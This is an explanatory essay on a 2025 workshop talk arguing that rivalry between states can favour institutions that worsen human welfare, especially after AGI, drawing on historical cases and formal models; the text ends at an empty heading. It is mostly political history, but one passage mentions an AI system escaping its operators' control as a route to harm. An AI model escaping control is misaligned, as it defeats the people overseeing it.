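# Morgan MacInnes on competition between states and human welfare after AGI: the 2025 workshop talk and the replies

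## The workshop, the speaker and the talk

"The History of Technologically Provoked Welfare Erosion" is a short talk that the political scientist Morgan MacInnes gave in Vancouver on 14 July 2025. It is about how rivalry between states puts pressure on the way they treat their own people. MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, argued that a technology can make lives worse without directly harming anyone, simply by giving an advantage to states whose institutions serve their inhabitants badly. If the competition is intense enough, those institutions spread and gentler ones disappear.

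MacInnes spoke at a workshop about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. He looked for parallels in history, while most of the other speakers talked about the future.

### The workshop

The workshop, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, took place at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest yearly meetings of AI researchers. Rylan Schaeffer's (2025) notes from the day, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, list David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as the organisers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the event and later published a recap, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

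Much research on AI safety deals with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The organisers wanted to discuss what comes after alignment. Their call for participants, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, described the problem as safeguarding human interests once AI surpasses human abilities. They hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", meaning which of the good ways a society might be arranged after AGI would last, if any.

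The call also listed questions for discussion, and some of them show why a political scientist who studies rivalry between states was on the programme. One was whether aligning each AI to a single person would be enough to solve global coordination problems. Even if every AI faithfully serves its owner, the owners may still be rivals, and each may do things to compete that all of them regret. Another was whether Malthusian conditions necessarily make it hard to preserve values that do not help anyone compete. (Thomas Malthus held that population tends to grow until it strains the food supply; "Malthusian" here describes any world in which competitors multiply until nobody has anything to spare.) The organisers also asked what empirical evidence could show which path the world is on, and a talk about history could at least try to supply some.

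The institute's recap lists thirteen talks, with recordings of 5 to 29 minutes. Joe Carlsmith's keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", came closest to MacInnes's theme. Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that put everything into replicating and consuming resources. Fazl Barez of Oxford spoke about which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, answered MacInnes directly. Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that an order that preserves welfare can hold under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

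Duvenaud did not think the day had settled the question, and he told the institute that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". One lesson he drew was that historical parallels help people think concretely about AGI, which supports MacInnes's approach. He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future.

The series continued with a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025, where Beren Millidge gave the talk later posted as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). The organisers announced a third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. In the call for that workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they still asked whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values".

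### Five terms

Several words in this debate have a technical sense, or a wider one than in everyday speech.

AGI, as defined above, requires breadth. An AI would qualify if it could run a national tax office, from drafting the rules to auditing firms and answering complaints, and do every other office job as well. A chess program is too narrow to count, even if it plays better than any person. The threshold matters for the argument because states have always needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AGI could weaken that need.

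Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations that govern a society, such as its form of government, property law and tax system. A constitutional rule that parliament must approve every new tax is an institution, while a tax cut in one year's budget is only a policy. The distinction is one of degree, but it is useful here because a government can reverse a budget within a year, while a change in who has the right to set taxes may last beyond the lifetimes of everyone who voted for it.

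Welfare here means how well the lives of a society's inhabitants go, which is broader than the common sense of payments from the state. A law that ends forced labour, for example, raises welfare even if the state pays nobody. The argument also depends on distinguishing welfare from national wealth and power, since a country can grow richer and better armed while most of its people live worse.

In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states. A state that loses a province to its neighbour has no police to call, so each state has to look to its own defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the standard reasoning that without a central authority, "states prioritize their own strength to ensure their own security". Anarchy in this sense does not imply disorder, and two countries may live under it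 and keep an open border for a century.

Competition between states therefore differs from competition between firms inside a country. Labour law forbids a factory owner from undercutting rivals by employing children for sixteen hours a day. It binds the rivals too, so nobody has to match the practice to stay in business. States also sign treaties on the treatment of their populations, but no authority can reliably enforce such a treaty against a strong state that breaks it.

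An equilibrium is a situation that no party can gain by leaving on its own. For example, where everybody drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. This equilibrium is also stable, which means that it recovers from small disturbances, so a few confused tourists driving on the left won't cause the whole country to switch.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it. Two hostile neighbours may each keep a huge army even though both would be safer and richer if both disarmed, because neither can safely disarm first. The organisers worried more about the converse problem, that a decent arrangement everyone prefers may not be an equilibrium because some party can gain by breaking away. When they asked about positive equilibria, they were looking for an order that is good to live in and that lasts when people pursue their own advantage.

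### MacInnes and the joint research

MacInnes works in political science at the University of Toronto. The published research closest to the talk is "Anarchy as Architect: Competitive Pressure, Technology, and the Internal Structure of States", an article in the December 2024 issue of International Studies Quarterly. The article is about how anarchy between states shapes what goes on inside them, and its subtitle covers most of the talk's subjects.

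Dafoe's own list of publications credits the article to MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, while the journal's contents page gives only "Morgan MacInnes and others". The institute credits the talk to MacInnes and Dafoe alone. Neither the institute nor Schaeffer mentions the article in connection with the talk, so calling the talk a presentation of the article would be a guess. The two clearly overlap in authors and subject, and the article remains the best guide to the research behind the talk, but MacInnes may not have made all of the article's claims in Vancouver. In particular, the talk was about welfare, a word that does not appear in the article's title.

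Dafoe had been working around this subject for years. His list includes a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology dictates the form a society takes, and a 2021 paper with R. Daniel Bressler and Robert Trager on "the Costs of Anarchy". The 2021 paper's subtitle, "When Welfare Improves Under Offensive Advantage", suggests that the research programme is not uniformly gloomy. An offensive advantage exists when attacking is easier than defending, and the three researchers were interested in when this improves welfare, even though it sounds bad for everybody.

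Dafoe worked at GovAI before he joined Google DeepMind. Garfinkel is now GovAI's executive director, according to his staff profile there, *Ben Garfinkel*. Patell, who gave the reply, also came from GovAI. So the sharpest public criticism of the talk came from the same circle that had produced the underlying research. That probably helps to explain why Patell accepted so much of the framework, including its competing states and evolutionary logic, but disputed what follows from it.

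### The record of the talk

The public record of the talk is small. The video runs 13 minutes, the longest after the two keynotes by Carlsmith and Richard Ngo. The organisers put the July videos online through a summary post, and pointed readers to that post again in a comment under *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture from the San Diego workshop. The written record consists of Schaeffer's notes, which summarise the talk in a handful of bullet points, and the institute's recap, which gives it one sentence.

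The two written accounts differ slightly in emphasis. According to the institute, MacInnes argued that competition in technology can push a state into weakening the safeguards its own people enjoy, because its rivals leave it little choice. Schaeffer recorded a claim about selection, namely that some institutions make states more competitive than others do, and that the competitive ones win out over time. The accounts are compatible, because harsher institutions gain ground whether a government gives way to pressure or refuses and then loses to a state that treats its people worse. But they call for different evidence. A historian testing the first claim would look for rulers who copied a harsh rival, while one testing the second would look for gentle states that were conquered or fell apart.

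Neither account includes a specific historical case, although "history" is in the talk's title. The institute mentions parallels with past episodes but does not identify them. Any detailed case used to test the argument therefore has to come from other scholarship, and it would be wrong to credit or blame MacInnes for choosing it.

### What MacInnes argued

According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes began by asking how AI might lead to a bad future and gave three answers: bad technology, bad actors and bad evolution. Schaeffer didn't explain the labels, but their meaning is not hard to reconstruct. Bad technology covers cases in which the AI itself does the damage, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. Bad actors are people who use a working system for a harmful purpose, such as a terrorist group that gets an AI to help it design a pathogen. In bad evolution, the AI works as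 intended and nobody has to want the harmful result. The technology changes which societies prosper, and the ones that do are worse places to live.

MacInnes's three routes line up well with the three nouns in the subtitle of a 2019 article by Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse, and Structure". Someone can repair the system after an accident or stop the culprit in a case of misuse, but the third route has no such obvious place to intervene. Even if engineers made every AI safe and the police caught every criminal who used one, the pressure of competition between states would be just as strong.

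The talk was about this third route. Its thesis, as Schaeffer recorded it, is that under sufficiently competitive conditions "seemingly benign technologies can degrade wellbeing" by giving a competitive advantage to welfare-limiting institutions, meaning those under which people live worse than they would under an available alternative. The reasoning is that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, and competition favors the institutions that make a society stronger, regardless of how well people live under them.

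Consider a hypothetical method of keeping records that is cheap, seems harmless, and is useful to hospitals and shops. It also lets a government find every household that owes taxes and every young man fit for the army. A state that uses it to tax and conscript more of its people can field a much larger force than a neighbour that holds back. The neighbour must then do the same or risk defeat, and people in both countries end up worse off.

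Nothing in the thesis is specific to AI. AGI would be another technology that changes which institutions win, though possibly a far more drastic one. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded five weeks after the workshop, Duvenaud suggested that once AI can do everything people do more cheaply, citizens become a liability to their state, and governments that try to preserve their citizens' rights may be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict those rights. This is one way the outcome MacInnes worries about might happen, but neither written account of the talk includes it.

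In the middle of his notes on the talk, Schaeffer wondered whether it was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The remark is rude but reasonable as a first reaction. Hardly anyone would deny that institutions affect both how people live and how their state fares against its rivals. The conclusion is much less obvious, and it depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". If competition between states is usually too weak to remove bad performers, the thesis may be true but of little importance. It would matter just as little if the institutions that make states strong were mostly ones that treat people well, because competition would then raise welfare. How strong the selection has been and what it has favoured are historical questions.

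## How competition between states selects their institutions

Schaeffer recorded the argument that competition selects institutions because they affect how well a society competes. The premise that institutions have this effect is easy to accept, since a state that doesn't collect taxes reliably may lose soldiers it can't pay, but the inference to selection needs more support.

Selection requires variation, differences in success, and retention. If every state in a region taxed its people the same way, no war among them could favour one way of taxing over another. The variation must also affect who wins, which is MacInnes's premise. Retention means that institutions last and pass to successors or imitators in recognisable form. If each new king redesigned the tax system from scratch, a good design might help win one war and then disappear when its designer died.

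States have no offspring, so their institutions are passed on differently from biological traits. Institutions can spread by conquest, when a victor imposes its own rules on the land it takes, or by imitation, when a government copies a rival that is doing well. A government may also reform before anyone attacks it because it expects to lose otherwise. Historians can count conquered states, but such reforms are much harder to document because the defeat never happens and the evidence is mostly what rulers said about their reasons.

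History shows plenty of variation in political institutions. Assemblies of all adults governed some communities, while others had councils of elders, mediators with no power to command anyone, or pharaohs. Retention is more doubtful, because the record of early states shows a lot of invention and frequent collapse, with no steady climb towards stronger forms. A selection theorist can fairly reply that evolution does not require a steady climb, and that lineages in nature die out all the time. But the more states fell to drought or quarrels over succession, the less rivalry between states explains which institutions survived.

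### Dafoe's account and the opening of Japan

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast Wiblin hosts, Dafoe explained how he thinks competitive pressure works. Dafoe co-wrote "Anarchy as Architect", and his explanation drew on his doctoral work from the early 2010s.

Dafoe had been arguing with sociologists and historians who stress that people choose which technologies to adopt. In a well-known line from that debate, technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

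He pictures this as layers of selection. People can decide locally what to build and how to live. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it faces economic competition, and over decades or centuries it usually faces a hostile neighbour as well. Dafoe placed the natural environment above both of these, since it can ruin a society that has beaten all its rivals.

The layers help explain why scholars who study single decisions rarely see competition at work. Wars are common over centuries but rare in any one year, and much of their influence comes through fear of them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrowed from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than build one plane after another and watch each crash. A government that reforms its army or tax system before a war is doing something similar.

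Dafoe acknowledged that an observer could just as well attribute the reform to an ideology of military greatness. If every reform counts as selection in anticipation, no reform can count against the theory. He therefore looked for a society that had long gone against the demands of competition, until outsiders visibly ended this.

He found it in Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the country had a feudal order with the samurai at the top and wanted little to do with the outside world. It had firearms at the start of the period. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and by Dafoe's account the Japanese lost the technology. (Historians dispute how complete the loss was.)

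In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated what their cannons could do to the shore, gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed and ended in the Meiji Restoration, which brought in a modernising government under the emperor. The new government sent people to the West to collect books on the industrial arts. It also changed the country's institutions, abolishing the feudal domains in 1871 and introducing conscription in 1873. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

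Perry did not conquer Japan. Its leaders reformed through both anticipation and imitation, since they could see what was coming and took the West as their model. Wiblin suggested that the old order had lasted so long because Japan is an island, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. The case is good evidence that competition can end a way of life that a country's rulers wanted to keep, but poor evidence that it erodes welfare, because the government that conscripted commoners also abolished the samurai's privileges over them. Dafoe chose the case for its clarity and said that most are messier, partly because societies also copy the rich and powerful for status.

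Competition may seldom be as harsh as it was for Japan. Rendall (2022) argues in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* that many policies are compatible with a state's survival. If he is right, a state can keep bad institutions, or unusually kind ones, for a very long time. Dafoe conceded to Wiblin that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics. Selection theorists also have a better reply, that we should count which institutions survive rather than which states do. Japan remained independent through the crisis, but the Tokugawa order did not survive it.

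### Why territorial states won in Europe

*Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) compares three forms of rule that were competing for the profits of long-distance trade in Europe by the early fourteenth century. Sovereign territorial states such as France and England had a single highest authority within fixed borders. City-states such as Venice also had borders, but they ruled over subject towns that kept much of their own law. City-leagues had neither fixed borders nor a clear ruler. The most famous was the Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns. By about 1650, the territorial state had gained the advantage over the other two.

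The competitors' resources do not explain this result. In the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions raised 60 per cent more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could field 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army of the mid-fifteenth century had about 14,000. Population does not explain the result either, because England held its own against France with 40 per cent as many people.

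Spruyt's explanation is institutional. A ruler with undisputed authority could stop members from leaving the common work to others, but the Hansa could not. It relied on each town to carry out its decisions, and its towns never agreed on a currency, weights and measures or a legal code. The league also had trouble making believable promises. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to the league's privileges. The league refused because it feared that England would bargain with the towns one by one. Territorial rulers gradually standardised coinage and measures, which gave them more resources for their wars.

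Conquest played little part in the spread of territorial states. No single defeat ended the Hansa. Some towns left it for the protection of a territorial ruler and others became states themselves, while the German princes copied the law and administration of territorial states. Rulers also preferred to deal with governments like their own. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities.

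Spruyt argues that the independent cities and tiny principalities of Germany and Italy survived until well into the nineteenth century, despite being weak, because they had the accepted form, with borders and a government that could speak for everyone inside them. This is his answer to the objection that weak states often survive, when selection by competition should remove them first.

I think of no reason why recognition of that sort should depend on how heavily a prince taxed his peasants.

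On this answer, competition still selects between states, but for something different. A small recognised state could treat its people gently or harshly, so the differences in welfare that MacInnes expects competition to remove could persist.

Spruyt also raises the possibility that a system of many states protects people, because they can leave. A ruler who could lose taxpayers to a neighbour has a reason to treat them better. The Huguenots' flight from France and the movement of Jews from Antwerp to Amsterdam both had large economic effects.

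Rivalry does not produce centralised states everywhere, either. The Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in southern India both faced growing military competition in the late eighteenth century. Oyo kept taking tribute from polities such as Dahomey, which sent cowries, coral, cloth and slaves each year. In Mysore, agents answerable to the capital replaced the middlemen who had collected taxes for a share of the proceeds. Cost probably explains much of the difference. A ruler must pay for roads, garrisons and officials before direct rule brings in any revenue. Tribute costs little to collect, although the payer can cheat. Where distances were long and transport was poor, war gave rulers no reason to switch to direct rule.

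A selection theorist can easily explain this by saying that the winning institution depends on the surroundings, and that better transport changes which one wins. But another possible explanation is that rulers take as much as they can whether or not a neighbour threatens them. Better transport would then lead to heavier extraction even in a world at peace, and ending the rivalry between states would do less good than MacInnes's argument implies.

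### Two centuries of technology adoption

Case studies can't show how general the pressure from competition between states is. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for it in statistics on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Established businesses lobby governments to block new technology that threatens them, and Milner and Solstad argue that a government has more to lose by giving in when it fears its rivals. Stalin made the same point in 1931, when he said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would "go under" if it didn't catch up.

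Milner and Solstad measured competition by how evenly power was spread among states. Their index combines each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. When a few states hold most of the power, the others have less to gain from trying to catch up, and the researchers also found fewer wars and armed disputes. They compared the index with yearly growth in each country's use per person of each technology.

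Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration went with a rise in the average growth rate from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, or about 31 per cent faster adoption. The effect was larger than that of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. In a test of the order of events, changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption.

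The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but the effective sample is much smaller because concentration takes only one value a year for the whole world. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on yearly averages, which leaves 188 observations, and the relationship held. Even so, two centuries contain only a few large swings in the balance of power, and something else may have changed at the same time.

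A bigger gap for MacInnes's purposes is that the study measures the spread of technology, and a country can buy tractors without changing its constitution. The study supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it doesn't show how adoption then affects institutions. One of its lesser findings even suggests that competition may not favor harsh government, since countries adopted new technology somewhat faster as they became more democratic.

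### What conflict favours

Even strong selection among states could favour institutions that are good to live under. The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica built mathematical models of which societies last when land changes hands through conflict. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* (2012), they conclude that conflict favours the societies with the most free resources. These are the output a society has left for attack or defence after covering subsistence, the rewards that keep people working, and other claims such as transfer payments and the consumption of elites.

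In the simplest case, a population of size z produces output Y(z) and each person needs an amount B to survive, so free resources are Y(z) − zB. Suppose each person needs one unit of food. Ten people on a stretch of land grow 40 units and have 30 to spare. Fifty people on the same land grow 125 units. Each of them is poorer than the ten were, but together they have 75 to spare, so conflict favours them. If the population rises to 160 and the harvest only to 160, everyone is on the edge of starvation and nothing is left for an army.

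So the model doesn't predict general misery, and Levine and Modica expect evolution to favour large, rich societies. But even a strong society disappears in the long run if it never tries to expand, because it doesn't win back the land that invaders take.

Levine and Modica's later paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), comes closer to MacInnes's thesis. It describes a society of producers and officials. The officials choose a level of state power, a, and the society's institutions have a degree of "exclusivity", χ, between 0 and 1. At χ = 0, taxpayers can appeal to the courts for ever and the state collects nothing, while at χ = 1 the tax collector can seize goods at gunpoint. The power to tax is the product χa, and producers work less as the tax rate rises. Officials would rather spend the revenue on jewellery than on swords, but they need swords to collect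 it.

Levine and Modica prove that the degree of exclusivity that maximises state power is never lower than the degree that maximises welfare, and is strictly higher unless ordinary people benefit a great deal from state power itself. Since the more powerful society tends to win land, conflict pushes institutions past the point that is best for the inhabitants, towards higher taxes and better-paid officials. State power need not be greatest when institutions are most exclusive, however, because officials who meet no resistance from the courts may need so little force to collect their taxes that they build less of it.

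The model also predicts that one state will dominate a region most of the time, unless outsiders behind strong natural barriers keep interfering. Levine and Modica checked this against history. A single state ruled China for about 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, and the figures for ancient Egypt and Persia are 87 and 84 per cent. The major exceptions are India, which had such outsiders in Central Asia, and post-Roman Europe, which had them in Scandinavia and England. The fit is impressive for so simple a model. But the percentages measure only how often one state dominated, not whether the dominant states taxed more heavily or treated people worse than the states they defeated, so the conclusion about welfare still rests on the mathematics.

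It also assumes that institutions spread mainly by force. In a similar model by the economist Jeffrey Ely, people move voluntarily to better-run places, so efficient institutions win. Levine and Modica reject that as an account of history because they doubt that neighbours usually welcomed newcomers. But Amsterdam did take in the people who left Antwerp, and a state that needs skilled workers and taxpayers has good reason to compete for them.

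## How a useful technology can make lives worse, from past cases to AGI

If conflict favours harsher institutions than the inhabitants would choose, as Levine and Modica's model implies, a new technology could strengthen that tendency or weaken it. MacInnes was concerned with technologies that strengthen it. The argument runs like this:

1. A society's institutions affect how well its inhabitants live.
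2. They also affect how well the society competes.
3. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time.
4. A new technology can change which institutions compete best.
5. So, where competition is strong enough, a technology that seems benign can lower welfare by giving an advantage to institutions under which people live worse.

Schaeffer recorded all of this except the step about technology changing the winners, which the conclusion takes for granted.

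The conclusion is only about what can happen. The organisers' post, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, is equally cautious and says that competitive pressure "sometimes" forces states to treat their citizens badly. One good historical case would be enough to show this. A forecast about AGI also needs a reason to think that AGI is one of the technologies that favour bad institutions.

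### The missing premise

The first four steps are equally consistent with a good outcome, in which the technology favours institutions that people live better under. Welfare erosion follows only if the winning institutions are worse for people than the ones they replace.

Levine and Modica's result about exclusive institutions and state power is one general reason to believe this. But Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, reach a conclusion that counts against it. They model a contest between a state's rulers and its civil society, meaning the citizens outside the elite. Societies with similar geography and economies can end up with weak states, states that dominate their citizens, or states that remain in constant competition with their citizens. The last kind develops the greatest capacity. One plausible reason is that a government that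 must bargain for its taxes has to become good at providing what taxpayers want.

Capacity is not the same as success in war, so the two models don't flatly contradict each other. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. In *Historical Government*, a review of how governments began and developed, Heldring (2025) argues that early governments sometimes fostered order and prosperity. Applying MacInnes's thesis therefore requires defending the missing premise separately for each technology.

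### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from MacInnes.

Suppose a region contains two types of state. People in type A have a welfare of 10 and people in type B a welfare of 4. Type A is also stronger, with a strength of 100 to B's 90. Each type starts with half the region's population, and each round of competition multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by the ratio of their strengths, 100/90. After ten rounds, A's share is about 2.87 times B's, or about 74 per cent of the population, and average welfare has risen from 7 to about 8.4.

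Now suppose a technology arrives at the start and makes everyone's life one point better, so welfare is 11 in A and 5 in B. It also strengthens both types, but B more, perhaps because B can order everybody to use it. A's strength rises to 110 and B's to 130.

| Round | A's share without the technology | Average welfare without it | A's share with the technology | Average welfare with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
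| 0 | 50% | 7.0 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 53% | 7.2 | 46% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 58% | 7.5 | 38% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 74% | 8.4 | 16% | 5.95 |

For two rounds the technology looks like an obvious success. From the third round on, the region is worse off than it would have been without the technology, even though life has improved in both types of state. All of the loss falls on people who live in type B but would otherwise have lived in type A. After ten rounds they make up about 58 per cent of the population.

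The result depends on which type of state gains more strength. If we swap the two figures, so that A has 130 and B has 110, average welfare after ten rounds is about 10. Someone who knew only that the technology had improved daily life in both types of state could not tell which result to expect.

The example also makes "sufficiently competitive" precise. If wars and economic crises were so rare that the region went through only one round in the period considered, the technology would have done more good than harm.

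### Farming

Dafoe gives farming as an example of a long-run change that left many people worse off. He told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that farming gave rise to inequality and warfare. He was arguing against the view that history is simply the sum of what people try to achieve. On that view, it is hard to explain a change that made most people's lives worse for thousands of years.

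Farming can spread without making anyone better fed because the same land supports far more farmers than foragers, and a larger group can take land from a smaller one, as in Levine and Modica's model. Farming also makes new institutions possible. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps for months, so a ruler can count it, take a share and feed soldiers with it. Farmers who object can't easily leave because they depend on the crops in their fields, whereas foragers can move away and have little worth seizing.

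The evidence on health comes mostly from skeletons. In many regions early farmers were shorter than the foragers who lived there before them. Their teeth had more decay, which a starchy diet would explain, and often more of the grooves that form in the enamel when hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth. Archaeologists estimate inequality by comparing the sizes of houses and the goods in graves. Differences in both tend to grow after farming arrives, though often only thousands of years later.

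Scholars disagree about how to interpret the skeletons. A disease marks the bones only if the person lives long enough for the bone to react, so a cemetery with many scarred skeletons may hold people who survived illnesses that killed others quickly. The pattern also varies by region, and in some places health seems to have changed little.

Even if farmers did live worse, competition may not have been the cause. Population growth of the kind Malthus described could have had the same effect on an island with no enemies. Rivalry between states cannot explain why the decline began, because people in the Middle East farmed for several thousand years before any state existed there.

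However, ancient DNA shows that farming reached much of Europe with migrants whose ancestors came from Anatolia, and that these migrants contributed more ancestry to the later population than the local foragers did. Many of those foragers probably never had the chance to choose between the two ways of life. Farming is good evidence that a productive technology can spread for centuries while ordinary people live worse. It is weaker evidence for the institutional mechanism MacInnes proposes, which fits the later period of kings and grain taxes better than the first villages.

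### Two cases from electricity

One of two smaller examples in Dafoe's interview comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long had many small power plants under local control, which according to Hughes suited the country's idea of democracy. Dafoe said this lasted until the Second World War, when the system had become too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid. But Parliament had voted for a national grid in 1926, in peacetime, so cost seems to have mattered more than war. The British lost some local control and got cheaper electricity, so the example hardly counts as welfare erosion.

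The other example comes from Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, who argues that nuclear power is more authoritarian than wind or solar power. A nuclear industry needs central direction and strong security to prevent abuse, while people can put up wind turbines and solar panels almost anywhere. If Winner is right, a source of clean electricity could give an advantage to states that already have a powerful security service. France is some evidence against this view, since it gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants and is still a democracy.

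### When competition made states treat people better

In October 1806 Napoleon routed the Prussian army in a single day. A year later the Prussian government announced the end of serfdom, and in 1808 it abolished the harshest corporal punishments in the army. The reformers thought that free men would work and fight harder than serfs. Prussia changed its institutions because a rival had beaten it, much as MacInnes describes competitive selection, but the new institutions were better for most of the people under them. The gain was uneven, since many peasants later had to give their former lords a third or a half of their land in order to own the rest.

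Mass armies had a similar effect on voting rights. Early in 1918, during the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Many soldiers had not qualified under the old rules, and it was hard to defend denying the vote to men who were being asked to risk their lives.

The economist Anton Korinek offers a broader explanation in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. For most of history, land was the bottleneck in production and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution reversed this. Once factories and machines could be built in growing numbers, output depended on having enough people to run them. A state that wanted to keep up with its rivals then had a reason to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, an online essay, describes the result as an implicit agreement in which citizens contribute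 labour and taxes in return for protection, economic security and a share of prosperity.

One reader of *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* objected that this history leaves out slavery, indentured servitude and the violence that Ford's security men used against union activists. This is a serious objection, because slaveholders in the American South needed their workers as much as any employer does, and stopped them from leaving for that reason. Being needed therefore protects people only when they can also refuse, by going on strike, moving away or voting the government out. Prussian peasants and British soldiers had some power to refuse, while slaves had very little.

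### What changes if rulers no longer need people

The claim that AGI could end rulers' dependence on their people comes from writers other than MacInnes. Korinek suggests AI may reverse the change industry brought about, because people stop being the bottleneck if labour itself becomes reproducible. In the call for the 2026 workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers asked how political systems can adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary".

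Rulers have depended on people in several ways, and AGI would not end all of them at once. It would replace office workers first, because by definition it does intellectual work. A state would then depend less on its taxpayers, since it could raise most of its revenue from the few firms that own the machines. Replacing soldiers would take longer, because it requires robots as well as intelligence. A government with a loyal robot army would no longer face the risk of soldiers refusing orders. During the August 1991 coup, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

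Officials can also refuse orders. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine how AGI could change the workings of government. By AGI they mean a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are both strong enough to check each other. They see no guarantee that this balance, on which liberal institutions depend, will last.

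Bullock and colleagues identify three ways such a system could upset the balance. It could take over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whether to grant an exemption or overlook a late form. It could turn a bureaucracy of many offices into something closer to a single system. And it could change how citizens' wishes reach the government. According to Schaeffer, Fazl Barez, who also spoke at the Vancouver workshop, warned that AI works in real time and can therefore bypass democratic oversight.

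Bullock and colleagues see danger on both sides of the corridor. AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state with little authority because private groups have AGI of their own. Life under absent Leviathans might be terrible, but MacInnes describes a different world, in which states survive by becoming harsher.

They also report a case that suggests AI may strengthen governments more slowly than expected. A tax department tested a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for following them up.

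None of this yet shows that states which look after their people would lose to states which don't. That conclusion still needs the missing premise, which AGI gives us a reason to accept. Today a government that pays for schools and hospitals gets part of the money back through more productive workers. If people no longer produce anything the state needs, the same spending is a pure cost in the competition with other states.

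How much this matters depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two states have equal output and that everything they don't spend on their people adds to their strength. One spends 30 per cent on its people and the other 5 per cent. Under the rule used in the earlier example, the generous state's share falls from half to less than 5 per cent in ten rounds. But AGI might make a society so rich that good lives for everyone cost only 1 per cent of output. Against a rival that spends 0.1 per cent, the generous state would still have about 48 per cent after ten rounds. It would eventually lose, but so slowly that almost any other advantage could outweigh the difference. I think this is the weakest point in the case for pessimism, because the technology that makes people unnecessary would also reduce the share of output needed to look after them.

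Duvenaud is more worried. Wiblin introduced their interview with the idea that democracy "might be a brief historical blip". Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly did not share in the enormous new wealth. Voters today also hold formal power, and it may protect them as poorly. Duvenaud's other example was of kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. But a modern figurehead king lives very comfortably, so people can lose power without losing welfare. It is harder to say whether a state would keep paying for millions of figureheads if a rival state did not.

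AGI would also remove one old reason for treating people badly, because a ruler who doesn't need human labour has no reason to enslave anyone. The more likely danger is that rulers would neglect people or seize the land and energy people need to live.

### State-building in the AI race

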